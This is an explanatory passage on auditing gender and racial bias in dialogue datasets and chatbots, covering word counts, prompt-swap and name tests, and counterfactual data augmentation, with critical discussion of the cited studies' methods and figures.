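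The researchers compared how often each word appears in biographies of men, biographies of women and gender-neutral pages. *Finance*, *presiding* and *oversee* were unusually common in the men's biographies, and *modelling*, *cooking* and *kisses* in the women's. The list for women also included *steamed*, *towed* and *aground*. These presumably describe ships, which English writers often call "she", so such a list is worth checking before drawing conclusions from it.

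Across 65,000 biographies, the classifier also gave the correct gender a higher average probability for women (0.96) than for men (0.90). Dinan and colleagues think this may be because biographies of women contain more gendered text. This explanation would fit the suspicion that LIGHT's writers mention a guard's gender mainly when the guard is a woman.

Separating the three roles can also reveal patterns that a single male share would hide. Dinan and colleagues ran the classifier on a collection of safe and offensive lines. Among the lines it labelled as male or female, it labelled 65% of the offensive ones and 42% of the safe ones as spoken by men. It labelled 71% of the offensive lines and 81% of the safe ones as about men. Offensive lines thus seemed more likely than safe ones to come from men and to be about women. These labels are guesses, however, and the classifier may have learned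 from films and reviews to associate rudeness with men.

The researchers also examined the 20 most frequent words in lines that the classifier labeled with high confidence as being about one gender. For women, 75% of these words were explicitly gendered, sexual or swear words, compared with 25% for men.

### Race, religion, region and disability

English has few word pairs for race or religion that work like *king* and *queen*, so auditors have to count descriptions of people instead. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) introduced the most extensive list of these descriptions as part of the HolisticBias dataset. The list has 594 descriptors for 13 characteristics, including disability, race and gender. According to *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), the dataset combines them with 30 nouns and 26 sentence templates to produce sentences such as "I am a disabled parent". It contains about 460,000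 of these sentences, all in English. Researchers mainly use the sentences as one side of a conversation, to see how a model replies, but the descriptors can also serve as a word list for an audit.

*ROBBIE* (2023) reports such counts for several popular training datasets. On average, a descriptor of race or ethnicity appeared in 0.94% of documents and a descriptor of gender or sex in 0.14%. Across four characteristics, the researchers found no strong relation between how unevenly a characteristic's descriptors appeared and how biased two chatbots were about it. This evidence is weak because the chatbots had learned from different text, but it doesn't support the idea that mentioning every group equally often would make a chatbot fair.

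Counting descriptors shows which groups appear in a dataset, but not how they are described. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes RedditBias, which was built by searching Reddit for text that combines a group with a negative attribute, such as *manipulative*. It covers gender, race, religion and queerness. This kind of search finds hostile generalisations in ordinary conversation, but on its own it would also return posts that quote a generalisation to reject it, and it would miss the farmer's wife, whose persona is entirely positive.

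*Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) introduces CDial-Bias, a Chinese dataset that covers race, gender, region and occupation. Its annotations are meant to capture more detail than word lists or yes-or-no labels. Annotators recorded whether a reply can be judged without the message before it, whether it expresses bias or discusses it, which group it concerns, and whether its attitude is biased, neutral or opposed to bias.

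The totals on the *CDial Bias* repository page show why these distinctions matter. About 39% of the roughly 28,000 exchanges are context-sensitive. A reply such as "That's why I'd never hire one" would fall into this group, and a search for the name of a social group would miss it. Some 16,000 exchanges express or discuss bias, and the annotators judged 45% of these to be biased, 52% neutral and 3% opposed to bias. Labelling all of them as biased would therefore be wrong more than half the time. *OpenEval* (2024) tests whether language models can recognise bias in a Chinese conversation by having them choose between similar labels.

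Race is especially difficult to audit because speakers rarely state it. Some researchers use dialect as a substitute, but pairs of texts in two dialects often differ in other ways. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a dataset that pairs African American English with standard American English. The instructions for creating the pairs also called for changes in vocabulary and formality, so an apparent effect of dialect might be an effect of formality. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' word list for race, which pairs *very good* with *supafly*.

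An audit can also cover who took part in the conversations. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) examines whether speakers labeled their own gender, whether they could do so in their own words, and what share of a dataset comes from people outside the categories male and female. It also examines how the researchers recruited them and whether the study describes an ethics review.

Correcting an imbalance among the participants doesn't necessarily change the content of their conversations. For *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (2026), researchers collected 4,210 conversations between language learners and an AI tutor. They resampled the data to reduce the share of female learners from 70% to 55% and removed conversations with fewer than 12 turns, which left 1,844. Neither step would remove any stereotypes from the remaining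 replies.

When one participant is a chatbot, auditors should examine the two sides separately, because a developer who trains a model on such conversations cannot assume that any bias in them comes from the human users. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) analyzes Chinese conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with GPT-based chatbots. The chatbots' replies expressed more solidarity with the speaker's own group and more hostility toward other groups than the users' messages did. The researchers consider this analysis exploratory because the conversations did not mention different groups equally often.

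### Bias and reasonable differences

Liu and colleagues object to counting gendered words at all. They argue that Dinan and colleagues never define gender bias accurately, so counting words confuses bias with reasonable differences between men and women. They also consider human judgements subjective and hard to collect on a large scale.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider it reasonable for a chatbot to call a woman an actress, because the word fits her gender. In another of their examples, someone wishes that a man could set foot on a particular sports floor, and the chatbot replies that it is sure he will be a great guest. When the message is about a woman, the chatbot replies that it is sure she is a little jealous. *Jealous* is biased in this context, although it would not appear on any list of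 gendered words.

This is a good objection to judging individual lines by their gendered words, and removing every gendered word would not make a dataset fair. But the male share describes a whole dataset. Every use of *king* in LIGHT may suit its line, and the game still has nearly three male words for every female one. Liu and colleagues' own fairness test would not detect that shortage of female words. The male share is a sound measure of representation, and the main mistake in the 2019 table is to call it "bias".

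Dinan and colleagues supply the missing definition in the classifier paper. In an ideal world, they say, texts about men and women would differ little except in explicitly gendered words, such as names and pronouns, and they treat any other statistical difference as bias. For their Wikipedia test, they removed many of the words that Liu and colleagues consider reasonable, and the classifier still did much better than chance. This is the best reply to the objection, but it is incomplete because the definition also covers differences that few people would call prejudice, such as the unusual frequency of *pregnant* in women's biographies.

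Liu and colleagues also have difficulty separating bias from reasonable differences. To collect unbiased training examples, they discard lines that are offensive, express strong emotion, or contain a word about careers or family. *Engineer* is on the list of career words, so the filter would discard "she is an engineer". When their finished chatbot calls one person a handsome man and another a beautiful woman, they count these descriptions as unbiased.

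## Testing a trained dialogue model for bias

Auditing a dataset does not show what a model trained on it will write. A model fine-tuned on LIGHT has already learned patterns from two billion Reddit comments, and the procedure that picks each word of a reply can make common words even more common. Outsiders cannot see the training data for most commercial chatbots. Researchers therefore also test the finished model, usually by changing a detail about a person in the prompt and comparing the replies.

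### Swapping words in the prompt

Liu and colleagues made their parallel context pairs from Twitter posts that contained a gendered word, such as *he* or *dad*. Their definition of fairness requires the same average score for both versions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C_A \sim T_A}\, M(D(C_A)) = \mathbb{E}_{C_B \sim T_B}\, M(D(C_B))$$

$C_A$ is a prompt that mentions group A, such as men, and $C_B$ is its counterpart for group B. $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the distributions these prompts come from. $D$ is the dialogue model, which turns a prompt into a reply, and $M$ turns the reply into a number, for example 1 if offensive and 0 if not. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such prompts.

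Nobody can try every possible prompt, and in a sample the two averages will differ a little even if the model is fair. The Z statistic compares the difference with what chance would produce:

$$Z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\frac{S_A^2}{n} + \frac{S_B^2}{n}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average scores. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference, which depends on how much the scores vary ($S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$) and on the number of pairs ($n$). If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a fair model would produce a result at least this extreme less than 5% of the time, and Liu and colleagues call the model unfair on that score.

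Each test used 300,000 pairs of male and female prompts. One of the chatbots gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male prompts and 40.1% of the female ones. That gap is 3.3 percentage points, while a typical chance difference would be about 0.13 points, so Z is −26.6. With this many pairs, even a gap of a quarter of a point would be statistically significant, so the size of a gap is more informative than its significance.

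Liu and colleagues tested a generative model and a ranking model, both trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They used a classifier to identify offensive replies, another program to identify strongly positive and negative ones, and word lists to find mentions of careers and family.

| | Generative model, male prompts | Generative model, female prompts | Ranking model, male prompts | Ranking model, female prompts |
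|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 22 | 35 | 138 | 147 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the generative model's use of career words. Both models also gave more varied replies to the male prompts.

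Liu and colleagues conclude that the chatbots are less friendly when they talk to women, but the results are better evidence of how the chatbots respond to prompts about women. Most of the swapped words refer to somebody the writer mentions rather than the writer. For example, a man or a woman could have written that "she" has a cute laugh.

Some swaps also change more than gender, such as *bachelor* to *spinster*, *governor* to *matron* and *tutors* to *governesses*. The list of family words includes *fiancee*, *maternal* and *pregnant* but not *fiance* or *paternal*, so part of the gap in family words may be the kind of reasonable difference Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude.

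Some prompts should get different replies depending on the person's group. A question about cancer screening, for instance, may need a different answer for a man and a woman. *Does Gender Matter?* averages over all prompts, whereas *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) first uses the help of domain experts to sort pairs of prompts into those that should get the same reply, those that need a reply that takes the person's group into account, and those for which either is acceptable.

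To test for racial bias, Liu and colleagues replaced standard English words with ones they associate with African American English, such as *dis* for *this* and *da* for *the*. The rate of offensive replies rose from 12.4% to 16.4% for the ranking model and from 26.1% to 27.1% for the generative model. The generative model's replies also contained about two-thirds more words from a list of unpleasant words.

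This test compares spelling and slang, but the paper reports the results as differences between white and Black people. Spelling doesn't reliably indicate race, since many Black Americans write *this* and many other people write *dis*. A model trained on Twitter may have seen *dis* mostly in casual posts with a lot of swearing, and may reply in the same style without having learned anything about race. The swaps also leave the grammar unchanged, so the prompt about "dis music" differs from standard English by only a few letters and isn't much like a dialect.

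The word lists also overlap with the swaps, so a chatbot that merely repeated words from the prompt could seem nastier to Black users. The swaps turn *cool* into *sick* or *ill*, and *a lot* into *mad*, and all three replacements are on the list of unpleasant words. They also turn *friend*, *family* and *rich*, which are on the pleasant list, into *homie*, *blood* and *balling*. A few swaps have the opposite effect, such as replacing *prison* with *pen*, and it is unclear how much the overlap matters overall. The rise in offensive replies is better evidence because it does not depend on these lists, although the classifier might mistake slang for rudeness.

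A bias test can include a control that changes the wording but not the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

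This objection is less serious for the gender results of Liu and colleagues. Random changes in both directions would cancel out in an average over 300,000 pairs, but both models gave more offensive replies to the female prompts. Using their own method, Yang and colleagues also found a consistent gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from biographies. The objection is more serious for race, because any unfamiliar spelling might push the replies in the same direction. A simple check would be to replace *this* with an ordinary typing error, such as *tihs*.

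### Introducing the speaker by name

Smith and Williams tested whether BlenderBot's conversations changed with a speaker's name. In their self-chats, one copy of the model opened with "Hi! My name is" and a name, and the two copies exchanged messages until each had produced six. The researchers used 383 names sorted by gender and, for a separate test, 732 sorted by gender and by race or ethnicity. A woman's name such as Danielle has no natural male counterpart, so they compared all the conversations that began with women's names with all those that began with men's. Both copies had randomly chosen personas, so any systematic difference over about a million conversations should come from the names.

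Besides *broccoli* and *poker*, the overused words included *home*, *mom* and *shop* after women's names and *salesman*, *warehouse*, *unemployed* and *drinking* after men's. The largest model also tended to mention occupations in line with the gender split of the American workforce, with receptionists more common after women's names and plumbers after men's. Most occupations came up more often after men's names. The personas did not always prevent stereotyping. One copy, given the persona of a mother of three who works as an officer, introduced itself as a stay-at-home mom.

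Replies to names common among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders often suggested that the name was unfamiliar. These names received 64% of the replies that contained "interesting name", 63% of those with "great name" and 60% of those with "cute name". White names received almost none of the "interesting name" replies. The compliments are friendly, but someone who hears one at every introduction may reasonably conclude that the chatbot treats them as foreign.

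Some of the other figures mostly reflect replies to a single name. The "real name" replies went almost entirely to names common among Black Americans, but Smith and Williams explain in an appendix that over 90% of them were to the name Prince. BlenderBot usually asked whether Prince Rogers Nelson, the musician's full name, was a real name or a nickname, so the figure is weak evidence of how it treats Black names in general. White names received 92% of the replies containing "that name", mainly because BlenderBot answered Martha by asking in capital letters why she had said that name. It had probably picked this up from jokes about a scene in the film *Batman v Superman*. Researchers can catch such cases by checking whether a result holds when they leave out any single name. The published table also lists the ten phrases used most unequally, so typical replies would differ less.

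To compare models of different sizes, Smith and Williams ran the classifier from *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* on about 920,000 self-chats per model. The classifier would be right half the time if the conversations contained no trace of the name's gender, so they measured bias by how far its accuracy exceeded 50%. They also calculated how closely the occupations mentioned after women's and men's names matched the workforce, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

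| Model | Parameters | Classifier accuracy above 50% | Match with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, large | 2.7 billion | 1.40 points | 0.58 |
| BlenderBot, medium | 400 million | 0.20 points | 0.20 |
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.57 points | 0.23 |
| BlenderBot, small | 90 million | 0.57 points | 0.02 |

The largest model was the most biased on both measures, but bias did not rise steadily with size. On the classifier measure, the small BlenderBot was more biased than the medium one. The models also differed in more than size, because the researchers trained the medium model to imitate the large one. The match with the workforce rose steadily with size across the three BlenderBots, but the smaller models left out some occupations. The researchers counted each missing occupation as half female, which pulled the smaller models' figures toward zero.

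The BlenderBot results alone would be weak evidence that larger models are more biased, but later work gives the idea some support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Gender trouble in language models* reports that bias increased with model size.

A score of 1.40 means that the classifier was right only 51.4% of the time. The classifier often misjudges even lines with clear signs of gender, so the score is useful for comparing models but does not measure the total amount of bias. It does seem to detect real bias, since the large model scored 0.15 for names that belong to one gender less than 75% of the time and 1.53 for names that do so more than 99% of the time. When the first speaker stated a gender outright, as in "I am a petite woman", the score rose to 2.92. The bias was strongest near the start of a conversation, soon after the introduction.

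### Amplification in LIGHT

Dinan and colleagues report that the model they fine-tuned on LIGHT amplified the dataset's gender bias. They looked at conversations in which the crowdworker's next reply contained female words but no male ones. When the model wrote that reply instead, nearly 78% of its gendered words were male. In one of these conversations, after a character gave her name as Abigail, the model made the other character answer that its name was Abigail too, and that it was the king of this kingdom.

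The crowdworkers' figure is 0% only because the researchers selected replies without male words, so its contrast with the model's 78% is less striking than it looks. These replies make up 7.6% of the test set. The model could not see them, and many conversations could continue with either a king or a queen.

Suppose crowdworkers mention a king in 70 of 100 such conversations and a queen in the other 30. A model mentions kings and queens at the same rates, but not always in the same conversations. In the 30 where the crowdworker chose a queen, the model would still choose a king about 21 times. Its replies there would be 70% male, even though overall it is exactly as skewed as the crowdworkers.

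A more useful comparison is with LIGHT as a whole, where 73.4% of gendered words are male. A model that used gendered words at that rate regardless of the conversation would score about 73%. The actual model scored 78% in the conversations where female words were most fitting. Hints that a woman was involved therefore had little effect on its word choice, and it probably did amplify the skew, but we can't tell from this score by how much.

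A proper test of amplification would give the model every conversation in the test set and compare the male share of its replies with the male share of the crowdworkers' replies to the same conversations. Any breakdown should group the conversations by something fixed before the reply, such as the gender of the character about to speak. Researchers could also run the test on the model before fine-tuning to find out how much of the skew came from Reddit.

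The test should also vary how the model picks its words. Dinan and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply. If a model assigns *king* a probability of 70% and *queen* 30%, always taking the more likely word produces *king* every time, so its replies exaggerate proportions that it learned correctly. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities would show whether this is the cause. Leaving aside very common words such as *the*, the only gendered nouns among the model's 20 most frequent words are *king* and *knight*, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

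### Paired tests of current chatbots

Chatbots now write long answers and rarely insult anyone, so counting offensive replies would miss most differences in how they treat people. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots judge the same bad behaviour differently in men and women. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own misconduct and asks for an opinion. In one, a beekeeper has spent money meant for the bees' winter sugar on a stand and told their partner to trust their vision.

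Language models wrote the scenarios without indicating gender, and other models checked them for hidden clues to it. The researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". They gave both versions to ten chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro score the answers. The table gives averages over the ten chatbots, separately for conflicts between partners and for public conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work.

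| | Partners, man at fault | Partners, woman at fault | Public, man at fault | Public, woman at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that put all the blame on the wrongdoer | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Condemning words per answer | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Share of the answer showing empathy for the wrongdoer | 12% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All ten chatbots blamed men more often in both kinds of conflict. The gap was much smaller for public conflicts, where the severity ratings were almost the same.

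The blame gap was larger for invasions of privacy, such as reading a partner's messages (26 points), than for minor violence (19 points). One possible defence of the chatbots, that violent men are on average more dangerous to their partners than violent women, doesn't explain this pattern. It might justify some difference in the scenarios about minor violence, where the severity gap was largest.

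In the scenarios about partners, changing the wrongdoer from a woman to a man also changes the wronged partner from a boyfriend to a girlfriend. The chatbots may therefore be harsh toward men, protective of women, or both. The public scenarios don't state the other person's gender, so their smaller gap is the cleaner estimate of the effect of the wrongdoer's gender. Adding same-gender couples would separate the two explanations.

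The scoring seems sound. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the wrongdoer's gender, and the automatic scores agreed with their majority verdict 76% to 83% of the time. Larger versions of Qwen3 tended to have larger gaps, and letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably reduce them. Training models to follow instructions often made their answers harsher toward men. OpenAI, however, found that reinforcement learning made ChatGPT's stereotyping much rarer, so the same stage of training may reduce one bias and increase another.

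*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) also found harsher judgements of men. It introduces 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differ only in gender and pronoun. Six families of models classified them as fair or unfair. The best-performing model was more likely to call a sentence unfair when it addressed a group of men, and more likely to call it fair when it was about one non-binary person.

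In other tasks, women are at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which five models suggested lower salary demands to women than to men with identical qualifications. Sometimes it is hard to say who is worse off. According to WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026), a Stanford team had four models comment on 600 school essays, with and without details about the pupil. The feedback was kinder to girls, who therefore got less help with their writing. Averaging these results into a single "gender bias" score would be meaningless.

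All these tests state the person's gender, but a chatbot may also respond differently depending on how someone writes. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One style used features linguists have found to be more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". Human raters checked 60 of the rewritten requests and judged that 57 still asked for the same thing.

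The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models. The style associated with women generally led to less formal responses with shorter words and a lower reading level. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications, and the effect on length was less consistent. Asking GPT-4 to sign the document with a typically male or female name made no significant difference, so a test that changed only names would have missed these differences in style.

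Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, describes this as less polished writing for people who use language common among women. That slightly overstates the measurements, because shorter words and easier sentences are not worse writing. Many editors would prefer them, although a lack of formality could hurt a job application. Dobson also points out that the effect applies to anyone who writes cautiously, including men.

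Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were copying the style of the request. The formality of a request for an email explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the response, so they conclude that copying is not enough to account for the difference. Their own example suggests that the difference could come from chat before the email. Asked directly for an email, the model started with the subject line, but when the request was "Let's compose an email together", it first said that it would be happy to help and suggested starting with a basic structure. Such chat makes a response less formal even if the email is just as good, so a stronger test would score only the email.

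The rewritten requests also exaggerate how people usually write. The researchers found hedges such as "maybe" in about 5% of the real requests in their source and questions such as "isn't it?" in fewer than 1%, but the rewriting added several such features at once. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current chatbots may respond differently.

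## Counterfactual data augmentation

Liu and colleagues tested chatbots by swapping the gendered words in a prompt. Developers can make the same swap in the training data, so that each conversation about a king also appears with a queen. Lu, Wu and colleagues called this method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). CDA takes little human work because a program does all the rewriting, but the program swaps words without accounting for their meaning.

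### The algorithm

For a dialogue dataset, a developer would follow five steps:

1. Choose a list of word pairs, such as *king* and *queen* or *he* and *she*.
2. Copy every training example that contains a listed word.
3. In the copy, replace each listed word with its counterpart, in the persona, the earlier conversation and the reply.
4. Add the copy to the dataset and keep the original.
5. Train the model on the enlarged dataset.

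Lu and colleagues define the enlarged dataset as

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

$D$ is the original set of examples, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, and $c$ is the swap. The answer $y$ stays the same because one of their tasks was to work out which words refer to the same person, and that does not depend on the person's gender. In dialogue, the correct answer is a reply that may contain gendered words itself, so the program has to swap those too:

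$$D \cup \{(c(x), c(y)) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

Suppose a persona in the style of LIGHT reads "I am the miller's wife. I cook and clean so that my husband comes home to a tidy house." A merchant asks her, "Is he at home? The king wants his flour." She answers, "He is out with his brother, and I must get on with my sweeping."

In the copy, the persona reads "I am the miller's husband. I cook and clean so that my wife comes home to a tidy house." The merchant asks, "Is she at home? The queen wants her flour." The answer is "She is out with her sister, and I must get on with my sweeping."

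| | Male words, original | Female words, original | Male words, copy | Female words, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Male words make up 87.5% of the gendered words in the original text and 50% in the two versions combined. Gendered words are as frequent as before, and the combined text keeps the description of the wife sweeping while adding one of a husband sweeping.

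Dinan and colleagues applied counterfactual data augmentation to LIGHT by copying every dialogue that contains a gendered word. In one exchange, a wife and a merchant discuss dust without using any gendered words, so a program would copy it only if it also checked the persona or the character's name.

### Why balanced counts should help

A model learns from how often things occur together. In a hypothetical dataset, 60 of 100 wives (60%) and 10 of 200 husbands (5%) talk about cleaning. The gender-swapped copies add 100 husbands, 60 of whom talk about cleaning, and 200 wives, 10 of whom do. Together, the originals and copies contain 300 wives and 300 husbands, and 70 of each (23%) talk about cleaning. Knowing that a character is a wife therefore no longer helps the model predict a line about cleaning.

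CDA can correct stereotyped associations even when a dataset has equal numbers of male and female words. "The king rules and the queen sews" has one of each, but it links ruling with the man and sewing with the woman. CDA adds a copy in which the queen rules and the king sews.

All this assumes that the swap changes only gender, so that the swapped reply suits the swapped conversation as well as the original reply suited the original one. It also assumes that the listed words carry all the information about gender. Otherwise, a model could still recognise the wives in the original data by other signs, such as their names.

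Lu and colleagues first tested CDA on programs that link pronouns to people. They measured how much more strongly a program linked *doctor* to *he* than to *she* in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late". CDA reduced the average gap across many occupations by 66% in one program and 68% in another, with almost no change in accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model, once with a plain swap of every listed word and once with grammatical rules that left some words alone. The plain swap reduced bias by 85% and the more careful one by 46%. The gap is not very surprising, because they also used the plain swap to create the test sentences. A model trained on those swaps should do well on that test, but it may do worse when gender shows in other ways.

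Another limit, for a model like the one Dinan and colleagues used, is that augmenting LIGHT balances the fantasy dialogues used in fine-tuning but does not change the two billion Reddit examples used in pre-training.

### Where word swapping goes wrong

Swapping English pronouns can introduce errors because *her* becomes *him* in some places and *his* in others. Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to choose between them. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, gave two rule-based programs a sentence about a woman kissing her friend's cheek. One produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. Swaps from male to female are easier, since *him* and *his* can both become *her*. The problem therefore affects LIGHT less than it would most datasets, because nearly three quarters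 of LIGHT's gendered words are male.

Words missing from the swap list cause a different kind of error. One LIGHT character admires a "sultry wench with fire in her eyes". The list that Dinan and colleagues used doesn't include *wench*, so a program would change only the pronoun, producing "sultry wench with fire in his eyes".

Some listed pairs are also wrong for the setting. Lu and colleagues pair *sire* with *dam*, as horse breeders do, so the swap would change a servant's "Yes, sire" to the king into "Yes, dam" to the queen. They also pair *groom* with *bride*, so a groom who feeds the horses in the castle stables would become a bride.

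Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object to swapping *manager* and *manageress* because people now use *manager* for women too, and treating it as a word for men may strengthen a fading association. They also point out that words such as *breastfeed* and *uterus* have no counterpart, so the copy of a sentence about a mother breastfeeding would describe a father breastfeeding.

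Swapping gendered words can leave the parts of an example inconsistent. In LIGHT's persona for the wife, every gendered word refers to her husband. If a program swaps the persona but overlooks the character's name, the result is a wife who cooks and cleans to keep a tidy home for her own wife. The character is plausible, but the copy still links wives with housework. A program that swaps single lines instead of whole conversations can also turn a king into a queen halfway through a scene.

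Implausible gender-swapped copies matter less in a fantasy game. LIGHT includes a king's chief wife, and a fantasy queen could equally have a chief husband. In text about real people, the swap creates falsehoods. One rewrite that Qian and colleagues collected turns Queen Victoria into a King Victor, who never ruled England. They consider this acceptable for many purposes, but warn against using such text to train a system that detects misinformation.

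Because of the grammatical errors and incomplete lists, Dinan and colleagues also paid people to swap personas by hand. Other researchers have tried to improve the program.

### Swapping names

A plain swap of gendered words leaves names unchanged, so the text still names Abigail but calls her "he". Lu and colleagues avoid such sentences by not swapping any word that refers to a named person. This keeps Queen Elizabeth a queen, but it also leaves unchanged whatever the text associates with every other named woman.

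Hall Maudslay and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence about Tom, a successful and powerful executive. The sentence appears unchanged in the copy, so the enlarged dataset has two male executives and no female one. They argue that this could strengthen the association between men and executives. That seems slightly overstated, because if the whole dataset doubles, the sentence's share of it stays the same. Still, the method leaves the association in place, and in a dataset full of named people, such associations could make up most of the bias.

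Their solution is to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and paired names that are similarly common and indicate gender similarly strongly. Frequency matters because if the program turned every James into a Sybil, the rare name would appear almost entirely in text originally written about men, and a model could use it as a new sign of a male character. The strength of the gender association matters because both men and women are called Taylor, so changing Taylor to John would sometimes leave a man as a man. An algorithm finds the set of pairs that best matches both criteria, and another program checks whether a word such as *Rose* or *Mark* is used as a name in the sentence.

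*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) explains that hiding names during training is a weaker solution because, once the model is in use, its input will still include real names, which correlate with gender. Smith and Williams tried a related remedy, name scrambling, on BlenderBot.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which replaces text instead of copying it. The program swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half, so the dataset stays the same size. Substitution avoids a side effect of copying, which makes almost every word occur an even number of times. It also makes it practical to treat several characteristics, whereas doubling the data for each of three characteristics would make it eight times as large.

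They tested the methods on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. Before treatment, words that people associate with men formed one cluster and words they associate with women formed another, even when the words were not gendered. Substitution with name swapping made these clusters 58% less distinct for news text and 39% less distinct for Wikipedia, more than any other method they tried. But a classifier could still tell which of the Wikipedia words had been associated with men and which with women 88.9% of the time.

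For a game such as LIGHT, the name list would need additions, since American birth records probably contain few wizards.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, changing a noun's gender requires changes to the words around it. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is *el ingeniero experto* for a man and *la ingeniera experta* for a woman. A program that swaps only the noun produces *el ingeniera experto*, which is ungrammatical because the article and adjective are still masculine.

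*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) divides the task into four steps. A program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, identifies the other words that must agree with it, and writes those words in their new form. The program got about 90% of the word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It had trouble with sentences such as "he is an engineer and a writer", because it could not link both nouns to the same man.

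To measure stereotyping, they compared the probabilities a language model assigns to masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer". Their method reduced the imbalance by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the difference in log-probability fell from 3.7 to 2.0, where zero would mean the two versions are equally likely.

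Plain swapping left that difference at 3.8 and damaged the model's grammar. The model learned the errors in the swapped copies and assigned a higher probability to the incorrect *el ingeniera bueno* than to the correct *el ingeniero bueno*.

Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tested how well methods developed for English, including plain swapping, transfer to Maltese. They translated an English word list into 193 Maltese pairs. Some English pairs had no Maltese equivalent, and others merged into one because *gal* and *chick* are both *tfajla*. The program altered 17.4% of 411,000 sentences. They checked 200 of the altered sentences and found grammatical errors in 25.5%.

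They then fine-tuned two language models, BERTu, which was trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, which was trained on many languages. The first test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, so an unbiased model would score 50. The second measures associations in the model's sentence representations, and lower scores are better.

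| | Stereotyped sentences preferred, before | After | Association score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu | 55.4% | 49.2% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| mBERTu | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| English BERT, for comparison | 60.5% | 55.6% | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Galea and Borg conclude that CDA was the best of the four methods they tried on Maltese. This is true for BERTu but not for mBERTu, which did better on both tests with a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the first test, they treat every decrease as an improvement, but CDA moved mBERTu's score from 1.2 points above 50 to 1.2 points below, which is no closer to 50. The English result is also mixed, because the association score got worse.

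Plots of BERTu's word representations suggest that much of the bias remained after treatment. Before treatment, the word for a female doctor, *tabiba*, was closer to "incompetent", and the word for a male doctor, *tabib*, was closer to "competent". The two words for doctor were still far apart afterwards. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with a classifier's success on the English embeddings.

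### Rewriting with a language model

A model trained to rewrite text can make changes that are not on any word list. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages to change the gender, race or age of a chosen person, and collected 98,583 pairs of originals and rewrites. They then trained a model to do the same when given a passage, the word to change and the target group, such as "woman" or "Asian".

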